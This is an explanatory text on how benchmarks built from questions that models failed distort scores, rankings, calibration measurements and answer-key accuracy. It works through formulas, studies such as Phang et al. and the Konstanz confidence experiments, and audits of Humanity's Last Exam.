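The filter also lowers the scores of models that took no part in it. If a second model solves each question with probability q, its accuracy on the questions that the first model failed is

$$\frac{E[q(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = E[q] - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,q)}{1-\mu}$$

The covariance measures how much the two models' solve probabilities rise and fall together across questions. The second model's score does not change if these probabilities are unrelated, and falls almost as much as the first model's if they are closely related. When the two sets of probabilities have the same variance, the first model's score falls at least as much as the second's.

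Suppose two models each solve half of the original questions. Each model's solve probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and the two models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. If the test keeps only the questions that the first model failed on one attempt, the first model scores 33.3% on a fresh attempt and the second scores 41.7%. A leaderboard would therefore show a gap of more than eight points between two equally able models.

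Keeping only the questions that one model failed can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 questions, model B solves 70, and both solve 60 of them. On the 20 questions that A failed, B solves 10 and A solves none, so B ranks higher on the filtered test.

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

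If a benchmark builder keeps only the 20 questions that model A failed, A scores 0% on the resulting test and model B scores 50%. A may solve a few of the 20 if it tries again, but it would have to solve more than half to regain its lead. If the builder keeps B's 30 failures instead, A scores 67% and B scores 0%, so the choice of filtering model determines which one scores higher.

Each filter removes the questions that only one model solves and keeps those that only the other solves. The test of A's failures, for example, leaves out the 20 questions that only A solves but includes all ten that only B solves. If the builder instead drops only the 60 questions that both models solve, A gets 20 of the remaining 40 right (50%) and B gets ten (25%). The order is correct, but the gap has grown from ten points to 25. Dropping a question that both models solve, or both fail, takes the same amount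 from both totals, so it can't change which is larger. This holds for the recorded answers, but the order can still change by chance when the models run again.

### Filtering with 18 different models

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied how much the choice of filtering model matters. They used 18 language models with between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the exact results are now mainly of historical interest. Two of the four English datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, consist of multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

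The researchers filtered each dataset's test questions once per model. Using the model's internal representation of each example, they trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data and dropped the test examples that a large enough share of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until a round removed few training examples. Then they tested all 18 models, which they had trained separately, on the remaining test examples and averaged the results over several runs. Because this filter uses many classifiers' answers for each example, a single unlucky answer matters less than in the one-failure filter above.

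The filtered sets were much harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Guessing among the three answers would score about 33%. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder sets on all four datasets. Scores fell less on the two common-sense datasets, where most models stayed far above chance.

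The ranking of the models was unstable, especially on MNLI and SNLI, where it changed greatly depending on which strong model was used for filtering. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the instability may be an expected result of the sets' difficulty. Nearly all the scores were between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. The top six models on the full MNLI test were within 1.2 points of one another, so they were hard to separate even before filtering.

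Random reshuffling can't explain all of these changes, though. When a model took the test filtered by its own failures, it usually fell several places from its rank on the full test. The only models that didn't fall were among the weakest, which had little or no room to drop. No model rose, although some of the weaker ones should have if the changes were only noise. The covariance formula predicts this fall in rank, because a model's failures resemble its own failures more closely than any other model's.

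Phang and colleagues found signs of the same penalty when people write questions to fool a model. In ANLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, writers saw immediately whether the model had failed. RoBERTa-Large was the target in the second and third rounds. Most other models scored at chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it, even though the researchers had trained their own copy on somewhat different data. The evidence is weaker here because only two of the 18 models had been targets for such datasets.

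Filtering also selected questions on which people disagree. Five annotators labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and the dataset builders accepted it if at least three agreed. The stronger the filtering model, the lower the average agreement on the examples that remained. The examples removed in the first round had consistently high agreement. The researchers couldn't tell whether the disputed examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They argue that such examples can still be valuable if models have to predict the range of human answers instead of the majority vote.

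They considered filtering with a varied group of models, which might spread the penalty more evenly. But this would cost more and would not remove the bias towards disputed examples, which appeared with every filtering model.

### How later benchmarks use and check such filters

TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a filtered half and an unfiltered half. Lin, Hilton and Evans first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on GPT-3, and dropped most of those it answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. By then they had learned what tends to fool GPT-3, so the unfiltered half is not a random sample of questions either. Still, if GPT-3 trails similar models by more on the filtered half than on the unfiltered half, the filter is a likely reason.

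*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, to which nearly 1,000 experts contributed. Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading language models. The question went forward only if the models failed to solve it or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed to expert reviewers, who selected the final set in two rounds.

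Contributors could also revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged them to do so when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for instance by changing the number of answer choices. Such changes can make a question better, but each new try is also another chance for the model to fail by luck. Suppose a model solves a question 80% of the time and small edits don't make it any harder. The model has a 20% chance of failing a single version, but a 49% chance of failing at least one of three.

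When the exam came out, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. o3-mini scored highest, at 13.4%, but took only the questions without images. Phan and colleagues point out that the low scores are partly by design, since the filter tried to remove whatever existing models could answer. They attribute the scores above zero to noise, because a model can fail a question once and guess it correctly later. They chose to keep such questions rather than filter more aggressively. As the table of required failures shows, further rounds of filtering would have pushed the scores of the models used for filtering closer to zero without providing more information about those models.

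"Humanity's Last Exam" says that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress", and a rough calculation supports this. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so a model that guessed at random on these and failed everything else could score up to 4.8%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored below that. A new model could score two or three points higher simply because it does not share the failures that shaped the exam. The filter also affects how overconfident models appear and how many wrong answers the key contains.

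*M-GATE* kept a sentence only if at least two of the five panel models failed on it, so one model's peculiar weakness was not enough. It also left the developers' flagship models off the panel, because selecting against the strongest models would have made the test look harder than it is for the models at the top of the leaderboard. Two flagship models did help break ties in the final selection, but *M-GATE* describes the effect as marginal.

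They then measured the remaining bias by rescoring the models of the other developers on the panel as they had Google's, on sentences that qualified without the developer's own panel model. Scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect judgement, and the best model on the full benchmark reached only 0.36. On this scale, the gains relative to the rest of the field were large for Meta's models (0.11) and for those of DeepSeek and xAI (0.07). OpenAI's models, like Google's, showed no material change (−0.01).

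The filter also put Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 at a disadvantage, although Grok 4.1 Fast was the only xAI model on the panel. Related models probably share many weaknesses, so replacing a filtering model with its successor doesn't make the comparison fair. But the remaining sentences had still caused errors in at least two other models, so the rescoring estimates which developers the filter favours, not how well any model would do on ordinary sentences.

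### A filter in the opposite direction

A benchmark builder can also keep questions because models succeeded on them, which biases scores upwards. If a model solves each question with probability p, and the filter keeps the questions it solves in a single attempt, its expected accuracy on a fresh attempt at those questions is E[p²]/E[p]. When p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, filtering raises expected accuracy from 1/2 to 2/3.

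*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. Language models wrote 3,350 candidate questions, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused to answer, to confirm that the questions called for a refusal. But refusing is also the right answer on the test, so the filter may favour those five models and models related to them.

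To check, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five developers with three models from other developers. On a scale from 1 to 10, those three averaged 6.17. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 8.81 and OpenAI's GPT models 8.75, but Qwen (6.27), Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) scored close to the three outside models or below them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores of Claude and GPT more likely reflect strong safety training than familiarity with the filter, since a general bias should have raised the scores of all five families.

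The evidence is less conclusive than this suggests. A test that treated each model as one observation found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but with only three outsiders it could easily have missed a real one. The 95% interval for the average difference ran from 0.03 to 2.11 points, which is compatible with almost no advantage or a very large one. Liu and colleagues also note that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that both filtered questions and took the test in their main comparison, scored 9.06, slightly below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36, but Opus may be the safer model. They acknowledge that they can't rule out a remaining effect.

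The rescoring in *M-GATE* is a better design because it compares the same models on different selections of questions. A model's general ability affects both of its scores, so it largely cancels out when they are compared. In the medical test, a difference between the groups could come from the filter or from the models. Also scoring every model on a random sample of the 3,350 candidates would have helped separate these two causes, if someone had independently checked which questions called for a refusal.

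### Why hard sets are useful

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to select difficult questions. One is headroom, the room a test leaves for better models to score higher. Phan and colleagues built their exam because leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of knowledge in many subjects. Near the top of the scale, most questions don't help show which model is better. If one model solves 98% of 1,000 questions and another 99%, the comparison depends on at most 30 questions that at least one of them fails. A much shorter test that included those questions would show the same difference in the number of correct answers.

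An evaluator can identify these questions only after both models have answered every question. For future models, she has to guess from past failures, which works only to the extent that the same questions are hard for the new models.

In the translation part of *M-GATE*, models translate 100 English sentences into another language and back, and judges score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survives. Four strong models scored between 4.33 and 4.51 on the full set. On the 50 sentences where these same four models had the lowest average scores, they scored between 3.96 and 4.22. *M-GATE* describes the increase in range from 0.18 to 0.26 as a gain in discrimination of roughly 40%.

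That figure needs caution because an average over half as many sentences is also noisier. If the differences between models vary about as much from sentence to sentence in both sets, the noise grows by a factor of √2, or 41%, which is as much as the range grew. The hard half would then separate the four models only about as reliably as the full set. Using half as many sentences is still a real benefit for a benchmark that its builders run on every new model.

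Keeping only the hardest questions can make models harder to tell apart. Before filtering, 18 models scored between 60% and 91% on MNLI, but on the hardest filtered sets their scores fell within about ten points of each other. A question separates two models only if one is more likely to solve it than the other, so a question that both always fail can't separate them. For this reason, *M-GATE* excluded from its translation task some kinds of sentences on which every model scores low, such as wordplay that depends on English sounds.

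### Which comparisons remain fair

The safest comparison on a filtered set is between two models that were not used to filter it and are not closely related to a model that was, because the questions were not chosen for either model's failures. Even so, the model that more closely resembles the filtering model will lose more from the filtering, and the final scores don't show this resemblance. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure how difficult the set is.

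When a test keeps only the questions that one model failed, comparing that model with a model that wasn't used for filtering is unfair to the first. This affects tests such as OpenAI's hard harassment set, which consists of earlier models' failures. Running the old model again corrects for bad luck on its first attempt, but the questions still concentrate on its weaknesses. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the old model scored 33.3% on a fresh attempt, while an equally able new model scored 41.7%.

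Testing only on the old model's failures also misses anything the new model has become worse at. If A in the table above is the old model and B is the new one, the test set includes the ten questions that A failed and B solves, but not the 20 that A solved and B fails. To find out whether B is an improvement, an evaluator must also test it on questions that A answered correctly. A random sample from the original pool would include both kinds of question in the right proportions.

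Scores on different filtered sets are not comparable, even if the sets come from the same benchmark. Each language in *M-GATE* has its own 100 grammar sentences, which are among the hardest the linguists could find. A model that scores lower in Finnish than in Czech may be worse at Finnish, or the Finnish linguists may have found harder sentences. *M-GATE* therefore advises readers to compare different models, or successive versions of one model, within a single language.

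## Why can a well-calibrated model look overconfident on a selected set?

A filter can change how often a model is right without changing how confident it is, so a model that is well calibrated on a random sample can look overconfident or underconfident on a selected set. At each level of confidence, the filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by the rate at which it keeps right answers divided by the rate at which it keeps wrong ones.

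### A balanced test set

Suppose a classifier gives each message a probability of being harmful, and these scores are well calibrated on a platform where 2% of messages are harmful. Among messages with a score of 10%, for example, 10% are harmful. An evaluator builds a balanced test set by keeping every harmful message and a random one in 49 of the harmless ones. This multiplies the odds of harm by 49 at every score. At a score of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 49:9, so about 84% of those messages in the test set are harmful.

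| Score | Harmful on the platform | Harmful in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.8% |

The classifier now seems to underestimate harm at every score, so it also seems badly overconfident that messages are harmless. A score of 10% means 90% confidence that a message is harmless, but in the balanced set only 16% of messages with that score are harmless.

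Dividing the odds in the test set by 49 undoes the change. If an evaluator instead adjusts the classifier until its scores match the balanced set, its scores will be too high on the platform, where only 10% of the messages it scores at 84% would be harmful.

### Filters on the input

A model can be well calibrated overall because it is overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence. (The numbers are invented.)

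| | Answers at 80% confidence | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 680 | 85% |
| Other languages | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The model would look overconfident by 20 points on a test set without English questions and underconfident by five points on an English-only set. An input filter doesn't affect calibration if, among answers given at the same confidence, the attribute it filters on is unrelated to correctness. When Corbin and colleagues filtered by distance from the decision boundary, calibration survived, presumably because the model's confidence already reflected that distance.

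Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that protects against such filters. It starts from a list of groups, which may overlap, and requires the model to be calibrated within each one. For every group G on the list and every confidence level c, the share of right answers must be within a small tolerance α of c:

$$\left| P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = c,\ \text{case in } G) - c \right| \le \alpha$$

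The model in the table fails this requirement for language. If it instead assigned 85% confidence to its English answers and 60% to the others, it would stay calibrated on a test set with any mixture of the two.

The protection covers only the groups on the list. Suppose that when a model is 80% confident, it is right on 90% of English medical questions and 70% of other English questions, while in other languages it is right on 70% of medical questions and 90% of the rest. If the four kinds of question are equally common, the model is right 80% of the time within each language group and within each subject group. But on a test of medical questions in other languages, it would be right only 70% of the time and so look overconfident by ten points.

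Even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on a set of questions chosen because it answered them wrongly. Its accuracy on those recorded answers is zero, whatever confidence it stated. If the model tries the questions again, its accuracy can still be far below its confidence.

### Keeping earlier failures

Suppose that a model answers many questions at confidence c, but its solve probability p differs from question to question. If the model is well calibrated, the average of p over these questions is c. Let v be the variance of p. An evaluator keeps each question that the model fails on one attempt, which happens with probability 1 − p. Since the average of p² is c² + v, the model's accuracy on a fresh attempt at the kept questions is

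$$\frac{E[p(1-p)]}{E[1-p]} = \frac{c - (c^2 + v)}{1 - c} = c - \frac{v}{1-c}$$

This is the earlier formula for regression to the mean, applied to each confidence level separately. At 80% confidence, its result depends heavily on how much the questions differ.

| Variance v | Example of such a set of questions | Accuracy on a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model solves each question 80% of the time | 80% |
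| 0.08 | It always solves two thirds and solves the other third 40% of the time | 40% |
| 0.16 | It always solves four fifths and never solves the rest | 0% |

The model was equally well calibrated before filtering in all three cases, although chance caused every failure in the first row and none in the last. In the last case, the information available to the model indicated that it solves four in five questions of this kind, but not which ones, so 80% was the right confidence to state for each.

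The largest possible variance is c(1 − c), which is 0.16 here. Dividing v by this maximum gives the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same question. If this correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

$$\text{accuracy on a fresh attempt} = c\,(1 - \rho)$$

The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore c times ρ, so for a given ρ it grows with confidence. With a correlation ρ of 0.5, accuracy falls from 90% to 45% among answers at 90% confidence, and from 20% to 10% among answers at 20% confidence.

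An evaluator can estimate v by running the model twice on every question before filtering. The share of questions that it solves both times should be c² + v. If the model's confidence is 80% and it solves 72% of the questions both times, then v is 0.72 − 0.64, or 0.08.

The derivation assumes that two attempts at the same question are independent, that the model states the same confidence on both, and that the evaluator marks the answers correctly. If confidence varies between attempts, the evaluator has to group answers by the confidence stated on the fresh attempt, and v alone no longer determines the result.

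A filter that requires several failures lowers accuracy further. If the solve probabilities follow a beta distribution, accuracy after k failures is c(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + kρ). At 80% confidence (c = 0.8) and a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), accuracy is 40% after one failure, 27% after two and 16% after four.

If a different model filtered the questions, the earlier covariance formula still applies within each confidence level. A model can therefore look overconfident on questions that another model failed, if the two tend to fail the same questions.

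### Hand-picked and random questions for people

Psychologists ran into this problem long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, people chose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and stated how confident they were, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their average confidence was usually higher than the share of questions they got right. By the end of the 1980s, many psychologists regarded this overconfidence as a stable flaw in human judgement that warnings and rewards did little to reduce.

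In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued that the choice of questions could make people look overconfident. They noted that apparently no study of confidence in knowledge had drawn a random sample of questions from a defined population. Experimenters used questions that were somewhat difficult and sometimes misleading. For example, a quiz writer is likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

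Their theory also explains why such questions would mislead people who judge their own knowledge well. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger can look for a clue, such as whether only one of them has a football team in the top national league. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 91% of such pairs. A person who relies on this clue and states 91% confidence is therefore well calibrated on random pairs. But if the quiz writer favors pairs in which the smaller city has the team, the same confidence is too high.

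To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. For the first, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The second set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. In a second experiment, 97 other students answered the general-knowledge questions and 210 pairs from a new random draw of 21 cities.

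| Questions | Mean confidence | Correct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, hand-picked | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, hand-picked | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

In both experiments, accuracy was about 19 points lower on the hand-picked questions than on the random ones, while confidence was only four to six points lower. Warning half of the students in the first experiment about overconfidence didn't change their confidence. When students were certain of an answer, they were right 90.8% of the time on the random questions and 72.4% of the time on the hand-picked ones. Calibration was therefore imperfect even on the random questions, where the near-zero overall difference between confidence and accuracy partly reflects underconfidence at the low end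 of the scale.

The two sets also differed in subject, since one was only about cities. To check whether this mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that were as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions, measured by how many students had answered each correctly. The students were overconfident on this subset too, with a very similar calibration curve. This shows that selecting for difficulty is enough to make well-calibrated people look overconfident. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original overconfidence, because picking questions that people had answered wrongly automatically lowers accuracy.

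The students seemed to know that quizzes are harder than their confidence in single answers implied. After every 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On average, these estimates were too low by about one answer on the hand-picked set and about nine on the random pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest that the students based these estimates on past quizzes, where most questions were hand-picked.

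### Is it selection or difficulty?

Juslin published similar experiments in 1994 and blamed overconfidence on the informal way experimenters chose questions from almanacs. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) report in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that his study and the one from Konstanz both found almost no bias on random samples, with 70% to 80% of answers correct.

Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions might have been too easy. Many studies had found a hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If so, the difference in accuracy between the random questions (72%) and the selected ones (53%) could explain the Konstanz result, regardless of how the questions were chosen. Griffin and Tversky also found overconfidence on questions about US states, where accuracy was 68% for population,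 51% for voting rates and 49% for levels of education.

Gigerenzer and colleagues had pointed to an older result that difficulty can't explain. In a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, people were more overconfident about general-knowledge questions than about the results of upcoming basketball games, although they got more of the general-knowledge questions right. Nobody could have picked the games for being misleading, because they hadn't been played yet.

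Juslin and colleagues later compared 95 sets of hand-picked questions with 35 sets of randomly sampled questions answered by other groups of participants. Average confidence was 73% on both. Accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked sets and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points and one point, respectively.

They then compared sets of equal difficulty, matching 29 hand-picked sets to 12 random ones among those with fewer than 70% of answers correct. Average accuracy was 65% for both groups. Overconfidence was ten points on the hand-picked sets and five on the random ones, each with a margin of two points. Both sides were therefore partly right, because the way experimenters chose the questions mattered beyond difficulty, but about half of the overconfidence at this level of difficulty also appeared in random samples.

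The remaining half need not be a flaw in judgement. Juslin and colleagues describe two ways in which measurement alone creates a hard-easy effect. First, the confidence scale runs from 50% to 100%, so errors in using it can only raise the stated confidence of a person who is guessing and lower that of a person who knows every answer. Second, overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so random error that makes a set look harder also makes people look more overconfident on it. An evaluator can remove this link by using half of the questions to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

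Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 random samples from their own laboratory. Before the corrections, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every ten-point fall in accuracy. Afterwards it rose by 2.0 points, with an interval that included zero. They warn that the corrections rest on assumptions whose errors may add up.

Harvey (1997) concluded in a review that some overconfidence remains when experimenters use representative questions. Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, designed an experiment to separate the sampling explanation from the hard-easy effect. His theory predicted that people would be more accurate on one of two randomly sampled sets, but accuracy did not differ as predicted.

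### The calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that leading models had failed. Phan and colleagues asked each model to state its confidence in every answer, from 0% to 100%, and reported the root-mean-square calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence, squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averages the squares and takes the square root. The error was above 70% for all eight models tested before release.

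The last column below gives the error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer, which is 100 minus its accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97.3 |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87 | 97.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | 93.4 |
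| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 | 86.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini took only the questions without images. The error for o3-mini is nine points lower than for GPT-4o, but it is no further below the error of an equally accurate model that is always certain. Its improvement therefore comes more from higher accuracy than from lower confidence. Only DeepSeek-R1 seems to have been much less confident than the other models in the table.

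Phan and colleagues take the high calibration errors as a sign that models make up answers instead of recognising what they don't know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) noted that most models still had calibration errors above 70%, but argued that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would never hallucinate, but its calibration error would be 100%.

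A filter can in principle produce almost any gap between confidence and accuracy, so even a model that was well calibrated on the submitted questions could have an error this large on the ones that were left. GPT-4o got almost every remaining question wrong, so an error of 89 means that it typically stated a confidence of about 90%. According to the formula for a single failure, a filter could reduce accuracy from 90% to 3% if the correlation between attempts were about 0.97. If five similar models all had to fail, a correlation of about 0.85 would be enough.

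Filtering probably did not produce the whole gap here. About 13,000 questions passed the filter. A well-calibrated model gets one answer in ten wrong at 90% confidence, so it would need about 130,000 questions to get that many wrong, but the organisers logged just over 70,000 attempts. At 80% confidence, it would need 65,000 questions, slightly fewer than the number of attempts logged.

This calculation treats each attempt as one question that a contributor tried on the models. If the organisers counted each model's try separately, there were fewer questions, and the limit on the filter's effect is tighter. The calculation also assumes that the expert reviewers, who reduced the 13,000 questions to 2,500, did not favour questions on which models were especially confident. If both assumptions hold, GPT-4o was overconfident even on the unfiltered questions.

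The case is less clear for DeepSeek-R1. Its error of 73 is within the limit, but a well-calibrated model would have had to solve about half or more of the submitted questions to get that error. That is possible, but experts wrote the questions to be hard. Wrong entries in the answer key also raise the measured error for every model, because confident correct answers get marked as mistakes. The high errors therefore probably come from a mixture of real overconfidence and selection, in unknown proportions.

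It is also unclear whether a model should be well calibrated on such an exam. In the example with a variance of 0.08, a model that answers 80% of all questions correctly gets only 40% of the filtered ones right. Unless it can tell the filtered questions from the rest, lowering its confidence to 40% would fix its calibration on the exam but make it badly underconfident elsewhere. The Konstanz students avoided part of this problem by estimating their total score separately. An evaluator could likewise tell a model how the questions were chosen and then ask it to predict its score.

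### How to separate the filter from real overconfidence

To find out how much of the gap comes from the filter, an evaluator would need a random sample of all submitted questions, including those the models solved. She would test the same model on this sample and on the filtered set, using the same prompt to ask for its confidence, and have experts check the answers to both. Overconfidence on the random sample can't come from the difficulty filter. Any additional overconfidence on the filtered set shows the filter's effect.

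Suppose a model's average stated confidence is 85% on the random sample, where its accuracy is 60%, and 80% on the filtered set, where its accuracy is 5%. (These figures are also invented.) Of the 75-point gap on the filtered set, 25 points existed before filtering and filtering added the other 50. Even the 25-point gap describes only questions that experts submitted to a difficult exam, and the model might be better calibrated on the questions people ask in ordinary use.

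An evaluator can also run this experiment on an existing benchmark that nobody filtered for difficulty. She would run one model several times on every question, record its confidence, and select the questions it failed on the first attempt. Comparing the model's calibration on later attempts at those questions with its calibration on the full set would test the formula directly. Repeating the comparison with a second model on the same selected questions would show how much of the miscalibration carries over to models that weren't used for filtering.

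*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) examines how well AI agents predict whether they have completed software tasks. Asking the agents to look for bugs before estimating their success reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT model and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude model. Selection is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the tasks were the same under both prompts. But the remaining gaps could be larger or smaller on a different set of tasks.

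*GRACE* (2025) compares models with people on the same questions, which reveal their clues one at a time. At points where few people have found the right answer, it penalises a model more for a confident wrong answer and rewards it more for a confident right one. Human results on the same questions help show whether a set is difficult for everyone. But they can't fully correct for a filter based on models' failures, because it selects for weaknesses that models share and people may not have.

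## Why do test sets filtered for difficulty contain more wrong answer keys?

A grader who follows a wrong answer key marks correct answers as failures. So a benchmark builder who keeps only the questions that models failed will keep nearly all the questions with wrong keys, but only some of those with correct keys. The better the models are, the larger the share of questions with wrong keys in the filtered set.

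Suppose that 30 of 1,000 questions (3%) have a wrong key. A model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly and fails 97. It also appears to fail all 30 miskeyed questions, unless it happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. That makes 127 apparent failures, of which 30, or 24%, are on miskeyed questions.

In general, let w be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on sound questions, and m the chance that its answer to a miskeyed question matches the wrong key. Then

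$$\text{miskeyed share of apparent failures} = \frac{w(1-m)}{w(1-m) + (1-w)(1-a)}$$

Keeping only the failures multiplies the odds of a wrong key by (1 − m)/(1 − a), according to the counting rule for filters. For w = 3% and m = 0, the share of wrong keys grows with a as follows.

| Accuracy on sound questions | Apparent failures per 1,000 questions | Miskeyed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 3% |
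| 50% | 515 | 6% |
| 80% | 224 | 13% |
| 90% | 127 | 24% |
| 95% | 79 | 38% |
| 99% | 40 | 76% |

Every row uses the same pool of questions. A developer who builds each new test from the latest model's failures will therefore get a worse answer key each time, even if the question writers are just as careful.

Requiring several models to fail makes the problem worse, because they usually all fail a miskeyed question. Suppose five models each solve 90% of the correctly keyed questions, and all five fail on 2% of them. Among the questions that all five fail, the odds of a wrong key are then 50 times higher than in the full set, and 61% are miskeyed.

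The table's last row also describes the answers a model gives at 99% confidence, if the model is well calibrated and wrong keys are equally common at every level of confidence. About three quarters of its apparent failures at that level are then mistakes in the key.

### How wrong keys could enter Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of filter. According to Phan and colleagues, contributors could submit a text-only question with a short exact answer only if six models all failed it. GPT-4o judged whether each model's response matched the contributor's answer, so if that answer was wrong, all six models would usually be marked wrong. The organisers also offered $500,000 in prizes, which rewarded contributors for finding questions that passed the filter.

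The expert reviewers could not be expected to catch all of these mistakes, because the organisers didn't require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid for error reports and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full, and both steps removed some errors.

Another clean-up step may instead have raised the share of wrong keys, because it removed mostly sound questions. The organisers looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This check would rarely catch a question whose key contradicts the published literature, because a model that found the right answer online would be marked wrong.

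The filter alone could account for many wrong keys. About 13,000 questions passed out of some 70,000 attempts, so the filter could have made wrong keys up to 5.4 times as common. At that upper limit, a rate of 3% among the questions that contributors tried would become 16%.

### Three audits with different answers

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them (±3.7 points at 95% confidence). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis.

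One of the disputed questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key listed oganesson. FutureHouse objected that researchers have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it to be a solid, and that published lists of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have failed the question.

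The organisers' estimates are lower. They asked experts from American research universities to review 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults throughout the exam, and then had a new sample of 300 reviewed. Phan and colleagues put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set, with a margin of error of about plus or minus four percentage points for a sample of 300. The figure covers all subjects, so it isn't directly comparable with FutureHouse's.

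A closer comparison is the organisers' later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. Several reviewers considered each case, and the question's author could answer objections. When Phan and colleagues instead counted every question to which at least one reviewer objected, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's, the rate was 25%. The counting rule explains seven of the 11 percentage points between the review's 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, and the remaining four are about the size of FutureHouse's margin of error.

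Both rules bias the count of wrong keys. When one objection is enough to count a key as wrong, the count includes reviewers' mistakes. But if authors respond only when a reviewer objects, their responses can only lower the count, because nobody rechecks the wrong keys that reviewers accepted.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first checked each problem, answer and written solution, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams then proposed repairs to faulty questions, again with help from models. Internal experts chose the final versions, certifying 1,143 revised questions and leaving 689 as uncertain.

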